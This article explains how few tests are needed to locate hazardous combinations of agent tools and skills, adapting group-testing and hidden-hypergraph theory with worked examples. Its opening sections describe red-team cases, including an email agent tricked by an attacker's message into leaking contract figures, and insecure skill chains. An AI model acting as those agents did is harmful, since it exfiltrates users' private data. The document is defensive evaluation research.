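# How many evaluations it takes to locate hazardous combinations of AI capabilities

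## Hazardous combinations and what a single test reveals

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. This software includes tools that read files, send messages or run code, and *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install much as they install apps. Some harms become possible only when particular tools or skills are present together. A *hazardous combination* is a set of tools, skills or both that together enable a defined harm, where removing any one of them prevents it. Making an agent safe without removing all its tools and skills requires knowing which combinations are hazardous, but 40 tools form more than a trillion sets, far too many to test. The question is how few tests are enough to find the hazardous ones. Mathematicians have studied questions of this form since 1943, when the problem was how to test blood samples.

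*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent with two skills, one that reads a user's email and one that sends email to any address. The test ran in an isolated laboratory network. The inbox held a message from a finance chief with contract amounts and another from an attacker posing as a business partner, who asked for the audit-related mail. The user asked the agent only to check the mail and handle whatever needed handling. The agent read both messages and sent the contract figures to the attacker. Neither skill could have leaked the figures alone, because the first cannot send anything and the second cannot read the inbox.

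Checks on single skills miss hazardous combinations by design. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that flags anything that can both read files and reach the network. A research assistant that only reads files passes, and so does a helper that only calls outside services. An agent with both installed has both abilities, so the same rule flags the installed set. Li and colleagues found 612 insecure chains of skills among 13,598 skills that had passed the security review of ClawHub, a public marketplace. Attacks on these chains succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across three agent frameworks and three models.

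Checking every pair would not be enough either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They tested updates in threes, trying all eight on/off settings: none, each alone, each pair, and all three. They counted a failure only if the agent did harm with all three updates on but stayed safe and useful in the other seven settings. This happened in 15 of 138 eligible triples on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security, and in 3 of 578 on a second benchmark.

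Whether a hazard has two members or three depends partly on what the evaluator counts as a member. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes a dangerous combination of three conditions: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email case above met all three conditions with only two skills, because the mail reader supplied both the private data and the attacker's message. If the evaluators had filled the inbox with friendly mail only, the same two skills would very likely have tested as safe. Before counting tests, an evaluator therefore has to decide which things will vary and hold everything else in a state where the harm can occur.

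### Terms

An *item* is a tool, skill, permission, model or ability on that list, and the evaluator can switch it on or off. A *test* is the verdict, harmful or not, on one chosen set of items. A *run* is one execution of the AI system. An agent may behave differently each time, so one test may need many runs. Li and colleagues, for instance, ran each chain up to twice on each agent and counted it as real if either run succeeded. The arithmetic below counts tests and assumes that every verdict is right, which real runs do not guarantee.

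A problem has *n* items and *s* hazardous combinations, the largest of which has *r* items. A *safe set* is a set of items that contains no complete hazardous combination, though it may contain parts of one or more. Mathematicians call this an independent set, the term used in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016).

A system is *monotone* if adding an item never makes a hazard disappear. Every subset of a safe set is then safe, and every set that contains an unsafe set is unsafe, so a list of the minimal unsafe sets determines exactly which sets are safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) builds a formal model of AI capabilities with this property. Under the model's rules, certain capabilities yield another when all are present, and capabilities are never lost. Joining two safe sets can still produce an unsafe one, because each may hold part of what a rule requires. Spera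 also examined 900 records of agents using several tools, and 42.6% contained at least one step with joint prerequisites. Most such steps are harmless, so the figure shows only that joint dependence is common in agent work. Monotonicity is an assumption, and it can fail, for example when the added tool is a filter that blocks the harm.

Where monotonicity holds, an evaluator needs four tests to confirm that a triple is a hazardous combination: the triple, which must be harmful, and its three pairs, which must be safe. The single items and the empty setting are subsets of the pairs, so they must also be safe and need no tests. Without monotonicity, the evaluator must test all eight settings. In general, confirming a combination of *r* items takes *r* + 1 tests with monotonicity and 2^*r* without it.

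A test plan is *adaptive* if later tests depend on earlier results, and *non-adaptive* if the evaluator fixes every test before seeing any results. A batch of tests that run together is a *round*. A non-adaptive plan has one round, because all its tests can run at the same time, while a fully adaptive plan may have as many rounds as tests.

### From pooled blood to hidden sets

During the Second World War, the US authorities tested every draftee for syphilis, using one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood from several men and analysing the mixture. A single negative result clears the whole group. If the result is positive, at least one man is infected, and the laboratory then tests each man separately.

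The saving is easy to work out. Let *p* be the share of men with the infection and *g* the number in each pool. The expected number of analyses per man is

1/*g* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*

The first term is each man's share of the pooled analysis. The rest is the probability that his pool contains an infection, in which case he needs an individual analysis. When 1% of men have the infection, the best pool size is 11, and the laboratory does about 0.2 analyses per man. For 1,000 men, that is about 91 pooled analyses and 105 individual ones. When 15% have it, the best pool size is three, and pooling reduces the number of analyses by 28%, compared with 1% when 30% have it.

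Dorfman set two conditions for testing in groups. Infections must be rare, and testing a group must cost less than testing its members one by one. For AI systems, this means that hazardous combinations must be rare among the possible sets of tools, and that a test with 20 tools on should cost about as much as a test with two. The second condition is plausible for software, because switching on a tool usually means changing a setting, but a model with 20 tools may need more runs before it uses the dangerous ones.

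*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the field that grew out of this idea. In the standard problem, some of *n* items are defective, and a pool tests positive if it contains at least one defective item. That rule fails for hazardous combinations. A set that contains only two tools of a hazardous triple tests as safe, and the evaluator gets no hint that those two were in it.

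*Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) credits Torney (1999) as the first to generalise Dorfman's problem. In Torney's version there are hidden "positive subsets", and a pool tests positive only if it contains every member of at least one of them. Dorfman's problem is the case *r* = 1, where each positive subset has a single member.

The literature since then is scattered because several fields arrived at the same problem and gave it different names. Molecular biologists and group-testing researchers call it *complex group testing*. Graph theorists call it *learning a hidden hypergraph*. A hypergraph is a set of points and "edges", each of which can join any number of points; the learner knows the points and has to find the edges. Researchers in computational learning call it *learning a monotone DNF from membership queries*. A monotone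 DNF is a logical formula such as "(A and B and C) or (D and E)", with no "not" in it. The learner chooses which letters are true and finds out whether the whole formula is true. *Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) sets out the equivalence between complex group testing and learning a hidden hypergraph, and *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2015) sets out the equivalence between learning a hidden hypergraph and learning a monotone DNF.

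| AI evaluation | Complex group testing | Hidden hypergraph | Monotone DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| item | item | vertex | variable |
| hazardous combination | positive subset | edge | term |
| test | test | edge-detecting query | membership query |
| safe set | negative pool | independent set | assignment that makes the formula false |

A theorem proved under any of these names holds under the others, so an evaluator can use results from all three. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) gives perhaps the easiest illustration, taken from chemistry. Someone pours several chemicals into one test tube, and a reaction appears only if the tube contains every member of some reacting set. The task is to find the reacting sets with as few tubes as possible.

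### What one verdict rules out

An example with fixed numbers lets us compare the methods. An agent has 40 tools and exactly five hazardous combinations, each made up of three tools, so *n* = 40, *s* = 5 and *r* = 3. The evaluator knows these numbers but not which tools make up the combinations.

The crude method is to test every set of up to three tools. With 40 tools, that means 40 singles, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, or 10,700 tests in total. An evaluator who is sure that every hazardous combination has exactly three tools can skip the singles and pairs, but that removes less than a tenth of the tests.

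A safe verdict on a larger set rules out many more candidates. If the evaluator switches on 20 of the 40 tools in a monotone system and the verdict is safe, that one test clears all 20 singles, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples in the set, or 1,350 of the 10,700 candidates. A harmful verdict on the same set shows only that at least one of the 1,140 triples is hazardous, not which one, so smaller sets are better for locating the hazard.

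The evaluator cannot freely choose which triples to test together. Austhof and colleagues explain that this makes the search harder than Dorfman's problem, even if the 9,880 triples are treated as the items and the five hazardous ones as the defectives. In ordinary group testing the tester can pool any items, but here the evaluator switches on tools, and the test includes every triple among them. For example, a test that includes the triples ABC and DEF must also include ABD.

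In a monotone system, the largest possible test, with every tool on, shows whether any hazard exists. If the result is safe, all of the roughly 1.1 trillion sets are safe. If it is harmful, at least one hazardous combination exists, which the evaluator in the running example already knew. Detecting a hazard therefore takes one test, and nearly all the testing effort goes into locating it.

Locating a hazardous combination is worth the extra evaluations because the remedies target only the tools involved. Li and colleagues suggest preventing an agent from seeing all the skills in an insecure composition at once, or warning users against installing them together. In the running example, removing one tool from each hazardous triple takes out at most five tools and leaves the other 35 or more safe to use together. An evaluator who has only tested all the tools at once cannot tell which ones to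 remove.

No test can identify a hazardous combination that contains a smaller one. Suppose tool A is harmful by itself, and someone lists A with B as a second hazard. Any test that includes both tools would show harm anyway, because it includes A. Abasi and colleagues use this example to show that no test can distinguish a system with both hazards from a system with only the first. The theory therefore requires that no hazardous combination contain another, which the word "smallest" in the definition already ensures.

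A pair of tools might leak one document, and the same pair with a third tool might leak a whole database. If the only verdict for harm is "harmful", both sets get the same result, and the test doesn't show that the triple does something worse. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to define the two harms separately, give each its own verdict, and look for the combinations that cause each one. One run can supply both verdicts, but finding the triple may require testing sets that the search for the pair would never have tried.

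### The counting bound

The crude method's 10,700 tests are an upper bound on the number needed. A lower bound comes from an argument that applies to any method. Bui and Scarlett use this argument for a special case of the problem. Each test has two possible outcomes, so a plan of *T* tests has at most 2^*T* possible sequences of outcomes. If two arrangements of hazards produced the same sequence, the evaluator could not tell which one was real, so 2^*T* must be at least as large as the number of possible arrangements. This also holds for adaptive plans, where earlier results determine the next test, because each result still only splits the remaining possibilities into two groups.

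With *s* hazardous combinations of exactly *r* items each, there are C(*n*, *r*) sets that could be hazardous, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The evaluator must pick out the right *s* of them, so

*T* ≥ log₂ C(C(*n*, *r*), *s*)

This is the *counting bound*. In the running example, C(40, 3) is 9,880, and C(9880, 5) is about 7.8 × 10¹⁷. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 59.4, so the evaluator needs at least 60 tests. If the evaluator knows only that there are at most five hazards of at most three tools each, the logarithm rises by only about 0.5.

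The bound grows slowly with the number of tools and faster with the number of hazardous triples. Doubling the tools from 40 to 80 raises it from 60 tests to 75, while the crude method goes from 10,700 tests to 85,400. Doubling the hazardous triples from five to ten, with 40 tools, raises the bound from 60 to 111. There are far more tests to save when hazards are combinations than when they are single tools, as in Dorfman's setting. With five hazardous tools among 40, the bound would be 20, and testing each tool by itself would take only 40 tests.

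The gap between 60 and 10,700 arises because a test gives more information when its outcome is harder to predict. A triple picked at random is hazardous with probability 5 in 9,880, so the evaluator can predict the verdict almost with certainty and learns almost nothing from confirming it. Aldridge and colleagues make the same point about testing soldiers one at a time for a rare disease. If the five hazardous triples have no tools in common, a random choice of 20 of the 40 tools contains at least one complete triple 48% of the time, so testing it gives close to the most information a yes-or-no verdict can provide.

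The argument doesn't guarantee that a plan with 60 tests exists. To reach the bound, every test would have to split the remaining possibilities nearly in half, but the evaluator can only choose which set of tools to test, and there may be no set that gives such a split. The bound also assumes that verdicts are reliable, that the system is monotone, and that the evaluator knows roughly how many hazards there are.

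No published work appears to apply this theory directly to how many tests an AI evaluation needs. Zhang and colleagues study the closest subject. They calculate that the number of possible combinations across their three kinds of component grows with the cube of the number of versions of each, but they propose monitoring the agent while it runs and do not ask how few tests would locate the failures. Spera estimates instead how many recorded agent trajectories suffice to learn the rules of a system, which is on the order of *n*^(2*r*)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. With 40 tools (*n* = 40) and three prerequisites per rule (*r* = 3), *n*^(2*r*) is already about four billion. That figure applies to learning from logs, without choosing what to try, and Spera lists the learning problem among the paper's open questions.

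## Finding one hazardous combination by repeated halving

An evaluator who knows that an agent is harmful with every tool on can find one hazardous combination by switching tools off and checking whether the harm disappears. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) describes a procedure that does this in about *r* log₂ *n* tests. In the running example, it takes at most 18 tests, or 21 if the evaluator does not know how many tools the combination has. The procedure assumes a monotone system and correct verdicts, and one wrong verdict can make the search continue in the wrong half of the tools.

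### Finding one necessary tool

Suppose the evaluator lists the tools in any order and switches them off one by one from the top. The verdict is harmful at the start and safe once every tool is off. In a monotone system, switching off more tools can't turn a safe verdict back into a harmful one, so the verdict changes exactly once. The tool whose removal changes the verdict belongs to a hazardous combination, because the tools further down the list can cause the harm with that tool but not without it.

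Going through 40 tools one by one could take 40 tests, but halving finds the same point in six. Angluin and Chen call this part of the procedure FIND-ONE-VERTEX. The evaluator keeps track of a *kept set*, which is every tool not yet discarded, and an *undecided group* inside it. Both start out as the full list. At each step the evaluator switches off half of the undecided group, leaves the rest of the kept set on, and tests:

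- If the harm disappears, the evaluator switches that half back on, and it becomes the new undecided group.
- If the harm remains, the evaluator discards that half for good, and the other half becomes the undecided group.

After every step, the kept set is harmful, but removing the undecided group would make it safe. If the harm disappears in the test, the kept set stays the same, and the test has shown that it is safe without the new undecided group. If the harm remains, the test has shown that the smaller kept set is harmful. Removing the new undecided group from it leaves the same tools as removing the previous undecided group from the previous kept set, and those were already known to be safe.

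Together, the conditions mean that every hazardous combination still in the kept set has at least one member in the undecided group. When that group shrinks to a single tool, every hazardous combination left in the kept set must include that tool. Hazardous combinations that contain discarded tools may not include it. For example, five hazardous triples may have no tool in common at first, but the search discards tools until the remaining triples share one.

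The order of the list affects which combination the evaluator finds. If each step switches off the upper half of the undecided group, the search discards tools from the top whenever it can and finds a combination near the bottom. An evaluator who cares most about a few widely used tools can therefore put them last. Chen and Hwang (2007) describe Johann's version of an algorithm by Triesch, a similar method in which each test also leaves out the tools at the top of a list.

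### Finding the other members

FIND-ONE-EDGE, the full procedure, repeats this search until the combination is complete. The evaluator first tests the tool just found by itself. If it is harmful, the search is over. If it is safe, the evaluator leaves it on in every later test and runs the same search on the rest of the kept set. The safe result ensures that the second condition holds at the start of the new search, when every other tool is undecided. After each further search, the evaluator tests all the tools found so far together and stops if they are harmful.

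Suppose an office agent has 16 tools, each harmless alone: (1) calculator, (2) calendar, (3) clock, (4) file search, (5) currency converter, (6) dictionary, (7) map, (8) music player, (9) notepad, (10) archive opener, (11) spell-checker, (12) timer, (13) email sender, (14) translator, (15) unit converter and (16) weather forecast. The harm is emailing salary figures to an outsider. The figures are in a compressed archive, so the agent needs file search to find the archive, the archive opener to read it and the email sender to send the figures. The evaluator knows only that the agent is harmful with all 16 tools on.

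| Test | Tools on | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–16 | safe | undecided: 1–8 |
| 2 | 5–16 | safe | undecided: 1–4 |
| 3 | 3–16 | harmful | undecided: 3–4 |
| 4 | 4–16 | harmful | found: 4, file search |
| 5 | 4 | safe | undecided: 5–16 |
| 6 | 4, 11–16 | safe | undecided: 5–10 |
| 7 | 4, 8–16 | harmful | undecided: 8–10 |
| 8 | 4, 10–16 | harmful | found: 10, archive opener |
| 9 | 4, 10 | safe | undecided: 11–16 |
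| 10 | 4, 10, 14–16 | safe | undecided: 11–13 |
| 11 | 4, 10, 13–16 | harmful | found: 13, email sender |
| 12 | 4, 10, 13 | harmful | combination complete |

The evaluator does not need to test the three pairs separately to confirm the triple. Test 2 included the archive opener and the email sender, test 6 included file search and the email sender, and test 9 included file search and the archive opener. All three tests were safe. In a monotone system, these results prove that all three tools are necessary.

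### The cost of one combination

Each test halves the undecided group, so finding one member among *n* tools takes log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. Finding a combination of *r* tools takes *r* such searches and *r* checks. Finding a triple among 40 tools takes 3 × 6 = 18 tests plus three checks. An evaluator who knows that every hazardous combination has exactly three tools can skip the checks, because the three tools found must be a complete combination. The trace above took 12 tests, fewer than the formula's maximum of 15, because discarding tools shortened the later searches.

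No method could use many fewer than 18 evaluations. Austhof and colleagues prove that finding a hazardous combination is equivalent to Dorfman's blood-testing problem when it is known to be the only one. A group of tools corresponds to a pool of blood samples, and the members of the combination correspond to infected samples, because switching off the group stops the harm exactly when the group contains at least one member. Finding a single hazardous triple among 40 tools is therefore equivalent to finding three infected men among 40, for which the counting bound is 14 tests. The equivalence fails when there are several combinations, because another combination can still cause the harm after the evaluator switches off a member of one. Halving still works, because its two conditions do not depend on the number of combinations.

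Find-Term, a procedure in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, removes smaller blocks. The evaluator divides the tools into 2*r* blocks and switches them off one after another, restoring a block only if the harm disappears without it. Each restored block contains at least one tool from the hazardous combination that remains, so the evaluator restores at most *r* blocks and discards at least half of the 2*r*. The evaluator then divides the remaining tools into 2*r* new blocks and repeats the process until only 2*r* tools are left, which are tested one at a time. This takes about 2*r* log₂(*n*/*r*) tests in total.

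Find-Term needs fewer tests than FIND-ONE-EDGE only when *n* is less than 2*r*², counting the checks in both. With 40 tools, that means combinations of five or more. The number of tests in Find-Term grows as *r* log(*n*/*r*) rather than *r* log *n*, but its formula has an extra factor of two, which matters at this scale. In the running example, it could need 24 tests. Unlike FIND-ONE-EDGE, Find-Term also requires the evaluator to know a limit on *r*.

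### Running tests at the same time

Halving is fully adaptive, because each test's result determines which tools to switch off next. If a test takes an hour, 18 tests take 18 hours, even if the evaluator can run many copies of the agent at once.

A simple way to save time is to run the next test at the same time as both tests that could follow it. Each round then completes two steps of the search with three tests, one of which turns out to be unnecessary. In the running example, this cuts the number of rounds from 18 to nine but raises the number of tests from 18 to 27.

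Kupfer and Nisan (2022), in *Finding a Hidden Edge*, work out the trade-off for hazardous pairs. Without random choices, finding one pair among *n* tools in *k* rounds takes a number of tests proportional to *k* × *n*^(2/*k*). To apply their two-round method to 40 tools, the evaluator forms ten groups of four and tests every two groups together, which takes 45 tests. At least one of these tests must show harm, and the second round tests all 28 pairs among the eight tools in that test. The total is 73 tests, compared with 12 for halving and 780 for testing every pair in a single round.

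Angluin and Chen reduce the rounds for combinations of any size with a randomised version, based on a technique by Damaschke. Each tool gets a binary number, and each digit splits the undecided group into the tools with a 0 in that position and the tools with a 1. The evaluator tests both halves of every split in one round, keeping the rest of the kept set on. There are three possible outcomes:

- Both halves of some split are safe. Every remaining combination then has members on both sides, so making one half the new undecided group leaves each combination with fewer undecided members. This can happen at most *r* − 1 times.
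- Both halves of some split are harmful. Each then completes a different combination, and the evaluator keeps one half at random and discards the other. This happens about log₂ *s* times on average.
- Every split has one harmful half and one safe half. In a second round, the evaluator narrows the undecided group to the harmful half for the first digit, then for the first two digits, and so on, testing all these groups at once. The results either identify a necessary tool or reveal a split of the first kind.

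The expected number of rounds is at most 2(log₂ *s* + *r*), which does not depend on the number of tools. Every two rounds use up to 3 log₂ *n* tests. In the running example, these bounds come to about 11 rounds and 96 tests, both more than halving needs when the follow-up tests are run early. The randomised version becomes useful when there are far more items. With a million items and the same five triples, halving takes 60 tests in sequence, while the randomised version still takes about 11 rounds, with about 320 tests.

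### The same search in software and language models

Programmers face the same task when they look for the smallest part of an input that makes a program crash, or the smallest set of requirements that contradict each other. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains and proves correct QuickXPlain, a halving method that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 and that is now common in fields from recommender systems to software verification. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) compares the number of tests it needs with that of two alternatives. In the worst case, QuickXPlain needs a number of tests that grows as *r* + *r* log(*n*/*r*), while removing items one at a time takes about *n* tests. Delta debugging, which removes blocks of items and tries smaller blocks when it can't remove any, can need a number of tests that grows with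 *n*².

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging to find out why language models refuse harmless requests. The items were the sentences or words of a prompt, and the search tested for a refusal instead of a harm. It isolated the words "create misleading" in a refused question about writing a misleading email for security training. The search averaged 14 model calls per prompt across six models and two collections of prompts.

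The search saved few calls, if any, because the prompts were short. Removing one word at a time would have taken about one call per word in a monotone system. The search took 10.6 calls in one collection, where prompts averaged 8.5 words, and 17.7 in the other, where they averaged 18.4. Zhou and colleagues warn that refusals may not be monotone, since different parts of a prompt can trigger a refusal for different reasons.

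*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied delta debugging to the descriptions that agents use to choose among skills, looking for the fewest clauses that would still lead an agent to pick the right one. The search used a simulated choice among six skills, which took about two seconds per call, and then tested the shortened description on a real agent. If the real agent failed to pick the skill, the method restored up to three of the deleted clauses, and if that also failed, it returned to the original description. An evaluator could look for hazards the same way, by searching in a fast simulation and confirming the result in the real agent. The confirmation would catch a combination that is harmful only in the simulation, but not one that the simulation missed.

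### Other combinations can remain

FIND-ONE-EDGE finds one combination but does not determine whether there are others. In the 16-tool trace, the calculator and the calendar were off in all 12 tests, so every verdict in the table would be the same if those two tools were a second hazardous combination. In the running example, four hazardous triples remain after the first search.

Removing a tool from the combination the search finds may therefore leave the agent unsafe. Maoz and Shalom give an example from software in which no program can satisfy all the requirements for a lift controller. Their search first returned three requirements that conflict, but there were five other minimal conflicts. All six included the rule that the lift must not go up unless someone has requested it. Dropping that rule resolves every conflict, but dropping either of the other two requirements in the first conflict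 leaves at least one other conflict unresolved.

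## Finding every combination and showing that none remain

After finding one hazardous combination, the evaluator can switch off one of that combination's tools and test the rest. If the verdict is still harmful, halving finds another combination. If the verdict is safe, the tool that is off might also belong to a combination the evaluator has not found. To show that the list is complete, the evaluator has to test enough safe sets to rule out every other candidate. If the five triples in the running example share no tools, finding them and showing that no others exist takes about 160 tests. Other arrangements of hazards among 40 tools can require more than a million tests.

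### What completeness requires

A safe verdict rules out every candidate inside the tested set. If the set contains a known hazardous combination, however, the verdict will be harmful whether or not the set also contains an unknown one, so the test rules out nothing. Angluin and Chen therefore define an *independent covering family* as a collection of safe sets in which every candidate lies inside at least one set, unless the candidate is or contains a hazardous combination.

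They show that every complete search must produce such a family. If a candidate lies inside none of the sets that tested as safe, then every test that included it came back harmful. Those tests would have come back harmful whether or not the candidate is hazardous, so the evaluator cannot tell whether it is.

Their example has six items and three hazardous triples, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,4,5}, which leaves 17 other triples to rule out. Six safe sets of four items each are enough to rule them all out. One of these, {1,2,4,6}, rules out {1,2,4}, {1,2,6}, {1,4,6} and {2,4,6}.

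The argument assumes that another hazard is possible. An evaluator who knew there were exactly five hazards could stop after finding the fifth. Real evaluators are unlikely to know this, so from here on the evaluator in the running example knows only that no hazardous combination has more than three tools.

### Five triples with no tools in common

Suppose the five triples share no tools. A *largest safe set* is a safe set that would become unsafe if the evaluator switched on any other tool. Each such set leaves out one tool from each triple and keeps the other 35 of the 40 tools on. With three choices for each triple, there are 3^5 = 243 such sets. Testing all 243 would rule out every other triple, but far fewer tests are enough because each set contains 6,545 triples.

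Suppose the evaluator picks sets at random from the 243. The hardest candidates to cover have two tools from one known triple and one from another. A random set contains both tools from the first triple with probability 1/3, because the one tool it leaves out of that triple must be the third. It contains the other tool with probability 2/3, so it covers the candidate with probability 2/9. The probability that *m* random sets all miss the candidate is (7/9)^*m*.

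There are fewer than 9,880 candidate triples, so the probability of missing at least one is at most 9,880 × (7/9)^*m*, which falls below 1% at *m* = 55. Single tools and pairs need no extra tests, because each lies inside some triple that the sets cover. The bound treats every triple as one of the hardest, but only 180 are. Counting each type of triple separately reduces the required *m* from 55 to 40.

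The whole adaptive search then takes at most 160 tests:

- **Finding the triples: 100 tests.** Each of the five searches takes up to 18 tests for halving and two checks. The third check is unnecessary because no combination has more than three tools.
- **Starting the searches: 5 tests.** The evaluator first tests with every tool on. After each of the first four discoveries, the evaluator tests with one tool from each known triple off. Those tests are harmful, because the triples not yet found are still complete.
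- **Showing that no others remain: 55 tests.** These are the random safe sets.

For comparison, the counting bound is 60 tests and the crude method takes 10,700. Before running the agent, the evaluator can avoid the 1% risk by having a computer check whether the 55 sets cover every triple and draw new sets if they don't.

A designed list of tests can be much shorter than a random one. In the table, the five hazardous triples are labeled A to E, and the tools in each are numbered 1 to 3. Each test switches off the listed tool in each triple and leaves the other 25 tools on. These eight tests cover all 9,875 triples that are not hazardous.

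| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With this list, the total falls from 160 to 113. The list also lets the evaluator recheck an agent with only 13 tests, for instance after its developer updates the underlying model. The evaluator tests the five known triples, which should still be harmful, and the eight sets in the table, which should still be safe. If all 13 results are as expected, the old list is still correct and complete for combinations of up to three tools.

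The size limit accounts for much of the saving. Without it, any of the 243 largest safe sets could turn out to be a hazardous combination of 35 tools. Only a test of that exact set would show it, because all its smaller subsets could be safe and every larger set contains a known triple. Mannila and Toivonen (1997), in *Levelwise Search and Borders of Theories in Knowledge Discovery*, proved a general version of this for data mining. In the worst case, verifying a list takes one test for each minimal hazardous combination and one for each largest safe set, or 5 + 243 = 248 tests here. Finding the triples and then verifying the list would take up to 353 tests. With a limit of four tools instead of three, the calculation that gave 55 random sets gives 137.

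### How small combinations can hide a large one

Suppose an agent has 24 tools in six groups of four. Every pair of tools within a group is hazardous, and the evaluator already knows all 36 of these pairs. One more hazardous combination consists of one tool from each group. The evaluator knows that it exists but not which six tools it contains.

A test with two tools from the same group is always harmful because it contains a known pair, and a test that skips a group can't contain the unknown combination. Only the 4^6 = 4,096 tests with exactly one tool from each group give information. Each checks a single candidate, so the evaluator may need 4,095 tests before only one candidate is left.

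The counting bound for this last step is 12 tests, because 2^12 = 4,096. Every plan needs far more than that, because any set large enough to contain many candidates also contains a known hazardous pair. With 40 tools in ten groups of four, the same arrangement has 60 hazardous pairs and one hazardous combination of ten tools. Finding that combination can take 1,048,575 tests.

If the six-tool combination causes a different harm from the pairs, such as deleting a database, and the evaluator gives a separate verdict on that harm, the pairs no longer hide it. Halving then finds the six tools in at most 36 tests.

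The number of tests also depends on whether the evaluator needs the full list. To approve one set of tools, the evaluator only has to test that set, even if other sets are hazardous. The 4,095 tests are necessary only if users could choose any of the 4,096 settings.

### The general bounds

The 24-tool example is one case of a theorem by Angluin and Chen, which *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* restates. With ℓ groups of *k* tools, the hazardous pairs and the last combination add up to

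*s* = ℓ × C(*k*, 2) + 1

and finding the last combination takes at least *k*^ℓ − 1 tests in the worst case. The number of pairs is roughly ℓ*k*²/2. If the last combination has *r* tools, there are *r* groups, so *k* is about √(2*s*/*r*). This gives the general lower bound for *s* ≥ *r*:

Ω((2*s*/*r*)^(*r*/2))

The symbol Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". Angluin and Chen first proved this bound in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (2004), and *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) still cites it for the general problem.

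When the largest combination has more tools than there are combinations (*r* > *s*), a different arrangement gives a lower bound of about (*r*/*s*)^(*s*−1). The tools are divided into groups that are each hazardous only as a whole, and the last combination contains all but one tool from every group. For example, suppose there are five hazardous triples and an unknown ten-tool combination made up of two tools from each triple. There are 3^5 = 243 possibilities for the unknown combination, and each test can check only one of them. These are the same 243 largest safe sets as before.

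Both bounds come on top of the *rs* log *n* tests that any method needs to identify the tools involved. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* also gives algorithms that come close to them:

- **For *r* > *s*,** the simplest algorithm tries every way of switching off one tool from each known combination. If any of these tests is harmful, it contains a new combination, which Find-Term then locates. The total grows as *r*^(*s*−1) + *rs* log *n*. A randomised algorithm tries fewer settings and nearly matches the lower bound.
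- **For *s* ≥ *r*,** the algorithms treat tools that appear in many known combinations separately. There are at most *rs* memberships in total, so at most *r*√*s* tools can appear in √*s* or more combinations. The randomised algorithm tries every choice of up to *r* of these frequent tools, and this is where the power *s*^(*r*/2) comes from. Its total is at most (*cs*)^(*r*/2 + 0.75) + *rs* log *n* for some constant *c*.

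For fixed *r*, the number of evaluations the second algorithm needs and the lower bound both grow as a power of *s* with an exponent close to *r*/2. Better algorithms therefore can't remove the exponential dependence on *r*. An evaluator can avoid it only by knowing more about the hazards or by getting more information from each run.

The bounds matter little in the running example, where *s* = 5 and *r* = 3, because the expression (2*s*/*r*)^(*r*/2) is about six. With 100 hazards of up to ten tools each, it is 3.2 million.

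### A theorem that seems to disagree

D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, proved that an adaptive search needs at most

*s* × *r* × log₂ *n* × (1 + o(1))

tests, even in the worst case. The counting bound grows at the same rate, so the search appears to be as good as possible. In the 24-tool example, however, *s* is 37 and *r* is 6, so *sr* log₂ *n* is about 1,018, although the search can require 4,095 tests.

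Both results are correct. The theorem describes the case where *s* and *r* stay fixed while the number of tools grows without limit, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as that number grows. This quantity covers everything in the total that does not grow with *n*.

The algorithm repeats three steps. First, it uses halving to find a new tool that belongs to some hazardous combination. It then tests every set of up to *r* of the tools found so far, to see which hazardous combinations they complete. Finally, it looks for a harmful set that contains no known combination. To do this, it turns on every tool outside the known combinations and tries every safe setting of the tools in them.

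Only the halving step depends on *n*. For five separate triples among 40 tools, it accounts for about 80 tests. The second step can take 575 tests, which is the number of sets of up to three tools among 15. The third can take 7^5 = 16,807, because each of the five triples has eight on/off settings, seven of them safe. The algorithm may repeat these steps once for each of the 15 tools, so the formula for the total allows about 260,000 tests. In that formula, the terms that the theorem drops are more than 3,000 times as large as the one it keeps. The actual number of tests can be far lower. Testing only the largest safe sets, for example, reduces the 16,807 tests to 243.

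Adding harmless tools to the 24-tool example shows how large *n* must be before the theorem becomes a useful guide. The 4,095 tests remain necessary however many tools the evaluator adds, while *sr* log₂ *n* grows slowly. It reaches 4,095 at about 357,000 tools, but reaches ten times that only when the agent has more than 2^184 tools.

### Combinations of equal size

The 24-tool example is hard because small combinations hide a large one. Suppose each test switches on each tool independently with probability *p*. A test then contains a particular pair with probability *p*² and a particular set of six with probability *p*^6. For a test to contain at most one of the 36 hazardous pairs on average, *p* must be at most 1/6. At *p* = 1/6, only one test in 46,656 on average contains all six tools of the unknown combination.

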